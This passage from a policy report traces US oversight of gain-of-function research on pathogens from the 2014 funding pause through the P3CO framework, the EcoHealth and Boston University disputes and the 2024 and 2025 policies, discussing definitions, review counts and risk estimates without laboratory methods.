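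The government had no general power to forbid the experiments, so it acted through its funding. It stopped affected work under existing contracts, but only asked scientists who already held grants, and those with no federal money, to stop. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* describes the pause as covering "continuation funding" as well as new awards. Grants usually pay out year by year, so a grant holder who ignored the request risked losing the next instalment. GBH's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reports that some recipients described what they got from NIH as "cease-and-desist" letters.

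### Eighteen letters, 21 projects

Published counts of the affected projects differ, mostly because they date from different years. In November 2014 the U.S. Government said that NIH had identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause and had written to the scientist in charge of each. It warned that the number could change as officials reviewed the experiments with those scientists. The 18 awards went to 14 institutions, and the Congressional Research Service compared them with 1,008 grants from the NIH institute that funds most research on infectious disease.

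NIH exempted seven projects in December 2014, two months into the pause. NPR quoted an agency email listing them as two influenza studies and all five studies that used mice to model MERS. When the pause ended three years later, NIH director Francis Collins told reporters that it had affected 21 projects, ten of which had received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. TheBlaze (2017) reports that five of the ten exceptions were for influenza studies and five for MERS studies, which would mean three more influenza exceptions after the first seven. Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses* reports that the other 11 projects were eight influenza studies and three MERS studies.

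Official documents from 2014 therefore support the figure of 18 letters, and NIH's email supports the seven early exceptions. The totals of 21 and ten come from what Collins told the press. They are consistent with the earlier numbers if NIH added at least three projects after its first round of letters.

### Why mouse and vaccine work fell under the pause

Ordinary laboratory mice do not catch MERS, so in 2014 scientists had no cheap animal in which to test drugs and vaccines against it. One solution is to adapt the virus until it makes mice ill, but this increases its pathogenicity in a mammal. KPBS (2014) reported that the researchers told federal advisers their changes would probably make the virus worse only for mice. That persuaded Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the H5N1 experiments, who said it seemed reasonable to release the coronavirus work from the pause because nobody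 was trying to make those viruses more contagious in people.

Influenza vaccines raised a similar problem. Manufacturers grow much of their vaccine virus in chicken eggs. Natural strains often grow poorly in eggs, so laboratories alter them to improve their growth. The Congressional Research Service noted a concern that the ban was too broad or too poorly defined and might cover work on seasonal vaccines.

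Both cases come from the same defect in the notice's wording, which described a change but set no minimum for how dangerous the resulting virus had to be. A mild virus that became slightly less mild in mice would count, and so would a bird flu virus that began to spread through the air between ferrets. The exception did little to separate the two, because it depended on urgency. A scientist whose experiment was harmless but not urgent could not easily call it "urgently necessary", and had to persuade officials that the definition did not apply.

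NIH exempted ten of the 21 affected projects, seven of them within two months. As a trigger, the rule had a high rate of false positives. Nobody can calculate its rate of false negatives from these figures, because no one counted the dangerous experiments on other pathogens that the pause did not cover.

### How Gryphon Scientific measured the risk

The Cambridge group had asked for a quantitative assessment, and NIH commissioned one from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. The resulting report, *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016), has separate parts on laboratory accidents, deliberate acts against a laboratory, misuse of published information, and benefits.

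*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) split its accident model into three stages. It first used fault trees to estimate how often an infection would occur outside containment. A fault tree sets out the mishaps that could lead to an escape, such as a spilled tube and a failed respirator, and combines their probabilities. A branching process then simulated person-to-person spread, with each patient infecting a random number of others, to find how often the chain of infection died out and how often it spread beyond local control. Finally, a model of the world's population estimated the resulting illness and death. The risk is the product of the three results.

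About 2% of laboratory infections with seasonal influenza would start a local outbreak, and about 20% of those outbreaks would become pandemics. About 0.4% of infections, or one in 250, would therefore lead to a pandemic.

The team had little data on how often accidents happen, so it mostly compared each altered virus with its natural counterpart. It found that an influenza virus as transmissible as a pandemic strain, and fatal in at least 5% of cases, would pose a greater risk of a global pandemic than any natural strain yet identified. No other combination of traits posed more risk than the 1918 influenza virus. Greater transmissibility could considerably raise the risk from bird flu and the two coronaviruses, because the natural forms spread too poorly among people to cause a pandemic. For pandemic influenza strains, which already spread well, the only trait that mattered much was resistance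 to antiviral drugs, and only in rich countries with large stocks of them.

Deliberate acts turned out to deserve as much attention as accidents. A thief who secretly infects a member of the public bypasses the health checks and isolation procedures that apply to laboratory workers. Casagrande calculated that one such act every 50 to 200 years would match the risk from accidents. The danger from published information was small for influenza because journals had already printed the methods. It remained significant for coronaviruses, although a lack of suitable animal models held that research back.

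The team judged that gain-of-function methods were critical for developing animal models of coronavirus disease. It told the advisory board that they were also the only effective way, at the time, to produce enough good seasonal influenza vaccine. In several other areas, safer methods could partly replace them. The work with the clearest benefits therefore included much of what the pause had covered by accident.

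### Objections to the assessment

Gryphon did attempt one estimate of absolute risk. It knew of no recorded infections in about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years. It calculated that if three had gone unnoticed, these laboratories might cause a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, objected that a figure in years makes the danger look remote. Lynn Klotz, a fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, converted it into expected deaths for work on bird flu that spreads between mammals. Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is a rate of 0.0015 a year. Gryphon put the rate in a SARS laboratory, which takes stricter precautions, at 0.03 times that of seasonal influenza work, and 0.4% of infections lead to a pandemic:

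0.0015 × 0.03 × 0.004 = 1.8 × 10^-7 pandemics per laboratory per year

If the virus infected a quarter of the world and killed 5% of those infected, about 90 million people would die. The expected toll would then be about 16 deaths a year for each laboratory, or about 1,640 for ten laboratories working for ten years. Klotz added that no board overseeing research on human subjects would approve a project expected to kill 16 people a year.

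The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on three infections that nobody observed, a spread rate for seasonal influenza, and a fatality rate that Klotz chose. Klotz thought the spread rate might be 50 times higher, which would mean 820 deaths per laboratory per year. The calculation is good evidence that a tiny probability can still be unacceptable, but it is a poor measurement of the risk.

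Other critics spoke at the advisory board's meeting in January 2016, according to its minutes (NSABB, 2016). Inglesby rejected the 1918 virus as a threshold of acceptable risk and said that the assessment of benefits mostly reflected the opinions of people who favoured the research. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, asked whether Gryphon had interviewed scientists who avoid gain-of-function methods. The team answered that all its interviewees used both gain-of-function and alternative methods, and that its requests to scientists who used only alternatives had drawn little response. This lends some support to Inglesby's complaint about the benefits. Fouchier, who favoured the research, complained that the model ignored extra safety measures in laboratories like his.

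The board's working group thought the study was thorough but hard to use. The NSABB pointed out that a slight increase over a large risk may matter more than a tenfold increase over a very small one. Comparing altered strains with the 1918 virus made almost all of them look acceptable, and differences of about twofold could be noise. Gryphon had also expressed risks and benefits in different terms, so nobody could subtract one from the other, and the decision was largely a matter of judgement, as Fouchier had predicted.

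### From the board's advice to the P3CO framework

The study was more useful for deciding which experiments needed closer review. In January 2016 the board's working group proposed three criteria for "gain-of-function research of concern", under which the pathogen would be highly transmissible, highly virulent and likely to resist control measures. By May it had reduced them to two and moved uncontrollable spread into the first. The change reflected some countries' inability to deploy public health countermeasures, according to *NSABB finalizes GOF guidance; White House to weigh in*, a report from CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota. A virus that rich countries could control might still spread freely in countries without those countermeasures.

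The full board adopted the recommendations unanimously on May 24, 2016, with minor edits. It called for multidisciplinary review of this small group of projects before funding, continuing oversight afterwards, and a public advisory body to keep the policy under review. A lack of data on laboratory accidents had hampered Gryphon, and the board asked the government to consider collecting such data and to find a way to cover privately funded work. It also concluded that some experiments should not go ahead, because their benefits could not justify their risks.

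In January 2017, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) turned this advice into guidance known as Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) did not bind any agency, but an agency had to adopt a review consistent with it before lifting its own pause. OSTP encouraged agencies to assign the review to officials who did not report to the head of the unit that wanted to fund the work, but it offered no extra money for this. It left private funding outside the guidance and promised to consider the question later.

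The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, took another 11 months to adopt its version. Under HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), a potential pandemic pathogen has to meet both parts of a test:

- It must be "likely highly transmissible" and probably able to spread widely and uncontrollably among people.
- It must also be "likely highly virulent", so that it would probably cause significant illness, death or both in people.

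An *enhanced* potential pandemic pathogen is one that results from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility, its virulence or both. Pathogens that circulate in nature, or that scientists have recovered from nature, do not count, however dangerous they are. Nor do pathogens altered in the course of surveillance or of developing and producing vaccines, including strains that grow faster. The framework applies to proposals that the funding agency reasonably anticipates will create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. The agency refers these to a departmental group, which judges them against eight criteria:

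1. Independent experts have reviewed the research and found it scientifically sound.
2. Reviewers can reasonably judge the pathogen to be a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible and equally effective method could answer the same question at less risk.
5. The investigator and the institution have shown that they can and will work safely and securely, and they can respond quickly to accidents, lapses in procedure and security breaches, limiting the risk and correcting the fault.
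6. Reviewers expect the investigators to communicate the results responsibly, within the law and the terms of funding, so that the potential benefits follow.
7. The form of funding allows for proper management of the risks and for federal and institutional oversight throughout the project.
8. The research is ethically justifiable, in the light of values that include avoiding harm, doing good, justice, respect for persons, scientific freedom and responsible stewardship.

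If a proposal fails any of these criteria, the group recommends against funding it. The second criterion requires that the pathogen be a real threat. It is meant to rule out building a dangerous virus that nature would be unlikely to produce, since studying one would do little to prepare anyone for a natural outbreak. The group can also approve a project on condition that the scientists change some experiments or add safety measures. It takes extra care over proposals that would produce any of seven effects, essentially those in the 2012 policy. The funding agency makes the final decision.

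| | Pause, 2014 | P3CO framework, 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pathogens | Influenza, MERS and SARS viruses | Any pathogen |
| Property | An increase in pathogenicity or in transmissibility | A result high in both transmissibility and virulence |
| Host | Mammals | Humans |
| Vaccine development | Covered if it met the definition | Exempt |
| Consequence | No new money without an exception | Review by the department, then a decision by the agency |

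The new definition corrected the errors that the pause had exposed. A MERS virus adapted to mice does not meet the first half of the test unless it also comes to spread easily among people, and the vaccine exemption covers strains grown in eggs. Dropping the list of viruses also extended the definition to pathogens that nobody had thought to list.

The framework relies on a property that is much harder to measure than the one used during the pause. Scientists can watch a virus spread between ferrets, and the pause in effect used spread among mammals as a proxy threshold for danger to people. The framework requires a direct judgement about spread among people, which nobody can test by experiment. Casagrande had warned the board that greater transmissibility between caged ferrets could not be translated into a specific rate of spread in human cities. The altered H5N1 viruses that began the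 dispute clearly met the 2014 definition, but virologists could disagree in good faith about whether they were "likely highly transmissible" among humans. The agency that wanted to fund the work would make that judgement first.

### Three years instead of one

NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, the day HHS issued its framework. The October 2014 notice had allowed six months for the board's advice and three for writing the policy. Each stage took about 19 months, for a total of 38. The board could not finish until Gryphon completed its study, which took eight months and began only after the board approved its design in May 2015. The delay after May 2016 is harder to excuse, because the framework's definition is almost word for word the one the board had already approved.

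For the 11 projects without an exception, the temporary halt could easily become permanent. Newser reported that Collins called these studies "probably obsolete" and expected any scientists who wanted to resume to start again with a new proposal. Scientists could also keep an award and use it for other work. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page from the HHS office that oversees the reviews, describes two projects whose money NIH redirected to work without gain-of-function experiments. Or scientists could win an exception, though the researchers with MERS mouse models still lost about two months during an outbreak of the disease.

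The Congressional Research Service called the pause's overall impact unclear early on, and no published study appears to have measured its effect on research output. Such a study would be difficult to do well. Twenty-one projects produce too few papers to distinguish a modest decline from ordinary variation, and the exempted projects would make a poor comparison group because officials chose them for their urgency. The small number of projects suggests that the direct harm to American virology as a whole was small, even if it was large for a few laboratories. But that number doesn't account for any scientists who avoided the subject because they expected trouble.

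Officials also may not have needed to stop any work to get a better definition. The early exceptions showed within weeks that the wording was too broad, but testing it on paper might have shown the same thing. In March 2016, Meyer, Ritterson and colleagues, writing for Gryphon, used imaginary projects to test the boundaries of the board's proposed definition (*Case Studies to Inform Discussions about Defining and Evaluating GoF Studies*, 2016). Officials could have tested their own wording the same way, on a MERS mouse study and a vaccine strain, before they announced the pause.

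A pause in research improves safety while it lasts, if it covers the dangerous work. This one left out other pathogens, and the government could only ask privately funded laboratories to join. It was to end when the government adopted a new policy, but there was no date for funding to resume if the policy was late. The officials who controlled the timetable lost little by being slow, while the scientists harmed by the delay had no say in it. The influenza researchers' own moratorium of 2012 had also overrun, but they could end it themselves.

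## 2017 to 2023: few reviews and disputes over what was covered

By September 2022, nearly five years after HHS adopted the P3CO framework, its review group had examined three projects. All three involved influenza and came from NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). ASPR lists a fourth referral, in 2024. HHS appeared to be the only department that had set up such a review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022).

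| Referred | Project | Review group's advice | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9, a bird flu | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released the money in 2019; support has ended |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released the money in 2019; support ended in 2020 |
| 2019 | Influenza research centres | Accounts differ | NIH funded the project without the enhanced-pathogen work |
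| 2024 | Undisclosed | Not acceptable as proposed | NIAID funded no part of it |

NIH awarded the first two grants in 2013, and the 2014 pause stopped their gain-of-function work. So by the end of 2023, the framework had brought the department only one project that the pause had not already interrupted.

Official accounts of the 2019 project conflict. GAO reported that the group found it acceptable with extra safety measures, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to other methods. ASPR says the group found the enhanced-pathogen parts "not acceptable for HHS funding as proposed". Both accounts may describe the same conditional verdict, but the number of refusals up to 2023 would be zero by the first account and one by the second.

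### What three reviews can show

Few reviews could mean that scientists proposed few dangerous experiments, or that officials failed to recognise many that were proposed. Three referrals, for example, could mean that NIH received three proposals that met the definition and its staff recognised all of them, but could equally mean that it received 30 and its staff missed 27.

The framework may also have worked by leading scientists to change or withdraw proposals. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that NIAID's procedures let applicants remove or change the work that would need departmental review, or submit a new proposal. An applicant who did so would have made the research safer without adding to the number of projects reviewed. The Congressional Research Service found no public data on projects that scientists withdrew after referral, and said such data might help policymakers see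 how much research the policy had stopped.

There is also no good count of the projects the department should have reviewed. NIH officials told GAO that from December 2017 to June 2024 the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the 15 agents on the dual-use list. NIH therefore had plenty of hazardous research to screen, but the figure doesn't measure how much of it needed department review, because most work on anthrax or botulinum toxin could never produce a pandemic virus and the list leaves out coronaviruses.

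Auditors could estimate the detection rate by having outside experts reread a random sample of the proposals that NIH did not refer. If the experts read 100 and found none that qualified, auditors could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of unreferred proposals qualified. At 250 projects a year, a 3% rate would still mean seven or eight misses. No published audit appears to have tried this. GAO examined procedures, and the health department's inspector general, who audited the most disputed grants, treated NIH's scientific judgements as outside the audit's scope.

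### Who had to anticipate the danger

The department's review group could review only proposals that a funding agency referred to it. At NIAID, a program officer looked for proposals that might qualify, and a committee of the institute's staff and leaders then decided whether to refer them. The group's advice was not binding, but GAO found that NIAID had written the group's recommendations into the terms of the two awards it funded after review. The weak point was therefore referral, because the institute that wanted to fund an experiment also decided whether anyone else would review it.

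Referral depended on what officials "reasonably anticipated", and GAO found that HHS had never set a standard for that phrase. One expert told GAO that some readers might take it to mean "more likely than not" and others might take it to mean certain. HHS and CDC officials agreed that the phrase was open to interpretation. NIH officials said the criteria were well defined, although NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to "err on the side of inclusion".

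The choice of standard matters a great deal when the harm could be a pandemic. Suppose ten projects each have an independent 10% chance of producing a pathogen that could cause one. An official who refers only projects that are more likely than not to do so will refer none of them, yet the chance that at least one produces such a pathogen is about 65%. A sensible threshold would be lower when the possible harm is greater, but the framework gave no number and no rule for choosing one.

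Officials also relied on applicants for much of their information. A virologist who proposes an experiment usually understands it better than a program officer does, and has an interest in describing its likely results as harmless. The virologist may be sincere, since people who have planned a study for months tend to expect it to go as planned.

### The Wuhan grant

The definition was hardest to apply to a grant called *Understanding the Risk of Bat Coronavirus Emergence*. NIAID awarded it in May 2014 to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, which passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Scientists there built chimeras, viruses that combine genetic material from two or more others, to study what newly discovered bat coronaviruses might do. Whether the federal rules covered this work is a separate question from the origin of COVID-19, which is disputed.

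In May 2016, after a progress report, NIAID wrote to EcoHealth that its grant-funded research might fall under the funding pause. EcoHealth replied that the planned MERS-like viruses were very unlikely to be able to cause disease. In July NIAID accepted that the chimeras were not reasonably anticipated to become more pathogenic or transmissible in mammals. It reviewed the grant again in 2018 and decided that the new framework did not apply either.

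NIH later gave GAO two reasons for that second decision. Nobody had shown that the bat viruses could infect people, so NIH did not consider them potential pandemic pathogens. NIH also did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more virulent or transmissible in humans.

The first reason depends on the starting virus, but the framework defines an enhanced pathogen by what the experiment produces. Even official summaries disagree on this. GAO describes the framework as including proposals to strengthen pathogens that are *already* likely to cause a pandemic, while the Congressional Research Service says reviewers look at both the starting pathogen and the result. NIAID referred two bird flu projects in 2018, although natural bird flu viruses spread poorly among people. Those projects would have been hard to include if a virus had to be highly transmissible in humans before the experiment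 began.

The second reason was a prediction, and critics thought it too confident. Some argued that the pause should have stopped the project and that the department should have reviewed it. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by an advocacy group, describes the committee's vetting as informal and stresses that the scientists were altering relatives of SARS and MERS, two of the viruses named in the pause. The critics' best point is that researchers were combining parts of viruses whose properties they did not yet know, which makes any forecast of the result weak. NIH could fairly answer that a *possible* gain differs from an anticipated one, and that a rule covering every possible gain would cover a large part of virology. The framework's wording does not settle this dispute.

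### A tenfold limit on growth

NIAID took a precaution in case its judgement was wrong. In its 2016 reply, EcoHealth had offered to stop work and tell NIAID if any altered virus grew faster than certain benchmarks. NIAID adopted the idea, so EcoHealth had proposed the limit on its own work. The terms for the grant's fifth year, issued in June 2018, required EcoHealth to notify NIAID immediately if an experiment produced a virus whose growth exceeded that of the natural strain by more than tenfold (one log). Further work might then need departmental review.

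This design was sensible. Virus growth is a proxy for danger, since a virus that multiplies faster in a laboratory is not necessarily more dangerous to people, but scientists can measure it. The design also changed the trigger from what officials expected to what researchers observed, which is the only way to catch a danger that nobody foresaw.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) examines the failure. EcoHealth's fifth-year report was due by the end of September 2019. NIH's rules required staff to follow up on a late report within 30 days, but the auditors found no sign that anyone did so until July 2021. EcoHealth submitted the report that August, nearly two years late, and NIH concluded from it that an experiment in Wuhan had exceeded the limit.

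EcoHealth disputed almost every part of this account. It said it had uploaded the report in July 2019 and that NIH's system then locked it out because the grant had been renewed. The auditors could confirm only that EcoHealth had started a draft. EcoHealth also said it had already described the same experiment in its fourth-year report, which it emailed to NIH in April 2018. NIH said it could not tell whether the experiments were the same. The oversight failed in either case, because NIH either had the result for more than three years without reacting to it, as EcoHealth's account implies, or learned of it only after the pandemic had made the grant notorious.

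They also disagreed about what "growth" meant. EcoHealth said virologists normally measure it by viral titre, the concentration of virus that can still infect cells. The Wuhan team had measured genome copies per gram, which include genetic material from dead and incomplete viruses. EcoHealth added that the altered viruses had higher counts only early in the experiment, with no difference by the end, and that the team had used few mice and never repeated the test.

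These objections to the data are reasonable, but they also show how much the condition left undefined. Suppose an altered virus has 30 times as many genome copies as its parent on the second day and the same number as its parent on the sixth. Whether it has passed a tenfold limit depends on the day and the method of counting, and the audit describes no rule for choosing either. The auditors did not judge the science. They agreed with NIH that a line in an annual report is not immediate notification, but found that NIH had never defined the process or the deadline for notifying it. NIH accepted their recommendation to define both.

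The Wuhan laboratory's notebooks might have resolved part of the dispute. NIH asked for them in November 2021, about 18 months after it had told EcoHealth to stop sending money to Wuhan. EcoHealth forwarded the request but had received no answer by the time it commented on the audit. A funder can require reporting as a condition of a grant, but it has little power to enforce that requirement on a foreign laboratory it no longer funds.

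NIAID handled a later EcoHealth grant in much the same way. On April 30, 2020, staff noticed a possible reference to enhanced pathogens in an application. They asked EcoHealth about it the next day, received an answer on May 5, and decided on May 7 that no further action was necessary. They added another stop-and-notify condition but did not send the application to NIAID's own committee, although the institute's guidance favoured referring such cases. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that NIH check whether staff were following the referral guidance.

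In December 2022, Congress passed a provision, now in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, that calls for agencies to identify and review research outside the policy if it produces "unanticipated results" involving enhanced pathogens. This formally closes the gap, but someone still has to notice the result and report it.

### The Boston University hybrid

In October 2022 Mohsan Saeed and colleagues at Boston University posted a study of a hybrid coronavirus. They gave the original COVID-19 virus the spike of the Omicron variant, the protein the virus uses to enter cells, and infected a strain of mice that is very sensitive to the disease. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that the hybrid killed 80% of the mice, while earlier research had found that the original virus killed all mice of this strain.

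On that comparison, the virus had become weaker. But the team was trying to understand why Omicron causes mild disease, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2022), and the hybrid was probably deadlier to these mice than Omicron. A rule about "enhancement" needs a baseline, and either parent of a hybrid virus could serve as one.

An NIH official said publicly that the university should have discussed the experiments with the agency beforehand. The university replied that it had no duty to do so because it had paid for the experiments itself. The team did have federal money for related research. The university's safety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work. Zimmer and Mueller found that federal guidance was vague about what scientists must disclose once a grant is under way, and that officials did not generally apply it to experiments conceived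 later.

A month earlier, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had published a similar study, in which they infected mice with coronaviruses carrying an Omicron spike. The FDA said the framework did not apply because its researchers had wanted to learn how the virus works, not to find ways of strengthening it. The FDA was arguing from intended use, although the framework depends on expected results. Thomas Inglesby disagreed, saying that any research that could be anticipated to strengthen such a pathogen needed review. A team in Texas also made coronaviruses with Omicron spikes, partly with federal money, to test vaccines. NIH would have looked at the team's proposals but did not send them to the department, and gave no reason.

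The select agent rules did not cover the Boston hybrid either. In November 2021 the CDC had added chimeras of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses to its list, after an official at one institution volunteered that such work was planned. GAO noted that the new entry did not apply to the Boston work because the team had combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus. The CDC had kept the COVID-19 virus itself off the list because listing it would have burdened laboratories that were diagnosing patients and developing treatments.

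Experts who wanted the study reviewed did not necessarily think it dangerous. Syra Madad, a member of the NSABB, said it seemed to meet the criteria for review. Jesse Bloom, a virologist in Seattle, thought the risk was not particularly high, since the virus was already everywhere and had evolved well beyond the strains in the experiment. Some scientists thought reviewers would have approved it. The case is evidence that a university, its funder and a federal regulator could not agree on what the rule required, but only weak evidence that the framework let through a serious hazard.

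### The 2023 findings

In its January 2023 audit, GAO recommended that HHS set a standard for "reasonably anticipated" and tell the public more about who sat on the review group and how it applied its criteria. HHS had kept the members' names secret, partly because staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. GAO also pointed out that the framework covered only applications for HHS money, and White House officials could not say how much similar research private funders supported. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the two recommendations on the framework and, according to a later GAO report, had carried out neither by December 2025.

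The NSABB reached its conclusions the same month. The government had asked it in January 2020 to examine the policies, but the pandemic interrupted the work for two years. NSABB (2023) found that the review group seemed to have the right expertise but needed to be more open. The board thought the framework's focus on human disease was appropriate, but noted that no equivalent existed for enhanced animal or plant pathogens.

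The board's main criticism was that the definitions were too narrow. The framework required a pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Deaths depend on the number of people infected multiplied by the share who die, so a very high value for one can offset a modest value for the other, as COVID-19 had made obvious. A virus that infected half the world's eight billion people and killed 0.5% of them would cause 20 million deaths, though few doctors would call it highly virulent compared with Ebola. The board proposed to include any engineered virus that could overwhelm the health care system, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*. That wording would also have made it harder to exclude a project on the grounds that its starting virus was harmless to people.

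The full board endorsed the report on January 27 with minor changes, CIDRAP's *Biosecurity advisers endorse tighter pathogen research reviews and recommendations* reported.

### Objections to broader wording

Many virologists wanted clearer rules but feared that broader ones would slow harmless research. Robert Garry of Tulane University asked officials to "tell us what paperwork we need to fill out" so that scientists could get on with helping the public.

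The concern has a sound basis, because virologists routinely alter viruses to find out what a gene does and often cannot be sure beforehand whether the change will strengthen or weaken the virus. Many common respiratory viruses spread easily and kill few people, so once high virulence is no longer required, much more depends on how reviewers interpret the remaining words. Delay could do harm in work like the Texas vaccine studies, where putting a new variant's spike on an older virus can save months of waiting for patient samples. Those months matter when health agencies are deciding whether people need a booster.

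Volume was also a problem. The department's group had handled less than one project a year. If broader wording had sent it only a tenth of NIH's 200 to 300 projects with listed agents, it would have reviewed 20 to 30 a year, not counting any coronavirus work. Most would probably have been false positives, and a group that approves nearly everything may stop reading closely.

Some scientists backed the board, however. The American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Commends NSABB's Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework* (2023) supported its work. A group of experts who had pressed for stronger rules praised some of its recommendations in the Center for Health Security's *Response to the NSABB Document “Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework”* (2023). Marc Lipsitch thought an earlier draft left a lot unaddressed. He and his colleagues wanted scientists to justify risky experiments by their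 practical benefits.

The objections had an effect. In September 2023 the White House asked for comments on ways to narrow the range of research that would face the heightened reviews, according to Awesome Capital's *White House seeks input on tightening rules for risky pathogen research* (2023), a blog's copy of a news report. The White House took comments until October 16 and issued a new policy the following May.

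## 2024 to 2026: wider rules for pathogen research and what they cost

On May 6, 2024, the White House replaced both the dual-use policies and the P3CO framework with a single policy, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), and gave institutions a year to prepare. The new rules required special review for more studies than the old ones, but they were narrower than what officials had proposed in 2023, according to a *Science* article reprinted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center as *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

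### Two categories and nine outcomes

Category 1 kept the three steps of the 2012 test. A project had to use a listed agent, experts had to expect a listed outcome, and the institution or funder had to judge that someone could misuse the results with little or no modification. The list of agents grew well beyond the original 15 to include every select agent, every pathogen in NIH's Risk Group 4 (lethal human diseases that doctors usually cannot treat), and most of those in Risk Group 3 (serious diseases for which treatments may exist). The new list covered SARS and MERS, which the 2012 list omitted. A footnote exempted several Risk Group 3 organisms, including HIV and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis.

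The nine outcomes for Category 1 were:

1. greater transmissibility within or between host species;
2. greater virulence, or virulence in a microbe that had been harmless;
3. a more potent toxin, or a new one;
4. greater stability in the environment, or greater ease of dissemination;
5. a changed host range or tropism;
6. less chance of detection by standard tests;
7. resistance to drugs, vaccines or other countermeasures;
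8. an ability to get past existing immunity, whether from vaccination or infection;
9. a host population that is more susceptible.

The 2012 policy exempted some vaccine research with a clinical or agricultural justification. The 2024 list had no such exception, so a good purpose no longer exempted an experiment under any of the listed outcomes.

Category 2 replaced the P3CO framework and covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The framework had applied only to viruses and bacteria likely to be highly virulent. The 2024 policy lowered the threshold to pathogens likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause "moderate to severe disease and/or mortality". Category 2 applied to work expected to make such a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity in humans, and to work with extinct pandemic pathogens. Reviewers then asked whether the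 result might threaten public health, national security or the ability of health systems to function. The reference to health systems follows the NSABB's 2023 advice about viruses that could overwhelm hospitals.

The 2024 policy set a standard for "reasonably anticipated", which GAO had complained was missing. An outcome is reasonably anticipated if people with the relevant expertise would generally "expect this outcome to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, though an outcome they think possible but highly unlikely does not count.

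The 2024 wording specifies whose foresight matters, which the 2007 definition of DURC had left open. It also sets a much lower threshold for review. A 10% chance of producing a pandemic pathogen is well below "more likely than not" but hard to call trivial, so a project with that chance should go to review under the 2024 wording. Experts could still disagree about a 1% chance, because the definition contains no number.

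Under the new policy, a pathogen counts as enhanced "regardless of its progenitor agent", so NIH could no longer have excluded the chimeras in the Wuhan grant on the grounds that nobody had shown the parent viruses to infect people. NIH could still have argued that it did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous, but that is harder to maintain when a non-trivial chance is enough for the policy to apply.

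Scientists flagged their own proposals. If the funding agency liked a proposal on its scientific merits, the university's institutional review entity (IRE) then checked the scientist's assessment and drew up a plan for managing the risk. The agency decided on Category 1 projects itself and sent Category 2 projects to its parent department for review. A scientist who got a covered result during a project had to stop and report it.

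Marc Lipsitch, who had found an earlier draft of the NSABB's advice inadequate, gave this policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways than the old guidance", though he was disappointed by how little the government would tell the public about risky projects.

### The order of May 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, the day before the new policy was due to take effect. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy. NIH implemented the order through two notices. The second, as quoted by the University of Maine, defines this research as work that enhances the pathogenicity or increases the transmissibility of an infectious agent or toxin. NIH said it would terminate such projects in countries of concern and in foreign countries without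 adequate oversight, and suspend all other such projects at least until the replacement policy was in operation. Every institution with an NIH award had to search its ongoing research for projects that met this definition. The Department of Agriculture also issued a reporting notice, according to COGR (2025), an association of research institutions.

*Science* reported that 40 projects were suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, in an article that the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) published in translation. Some antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen also stopped. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, and the White House had removed it by name from Category 1 only a year earlier. The suspension of about twenty tuberculosis projects is therefore fairly good evidence that the order's definition covered work that earlier officials had considered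 and decided to leave alone. It doesn't show that all of the work was harmless, because the report's count includes no details of the experiments.

Some researchers had welcomed the order in principle. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch supported it cautiously, while other experts thought its wording so vague and broad that it could stop low-risk studies with high potential benefits.

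By September 2025 the replacement had missed its deadline, Reason (2025) reported, and it took another ten months to appear. In the meantime, two sets of rules seem to have operated together. The 2024 policy covered awards made from May 6, 2025, and NIH had told institutions to assess awards already running on that date. The government's 2026 document replaces the 2024 policy by name, so the order evidently had not cancelled it. But a project that fitted the order's definition was suspended even if the 2024 policy would have allowed it after review. It is unclear how often agencies used the two categories during those 14 months, and there seems to be no public count of the reviews.

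### From a list of agents to a test of consequences

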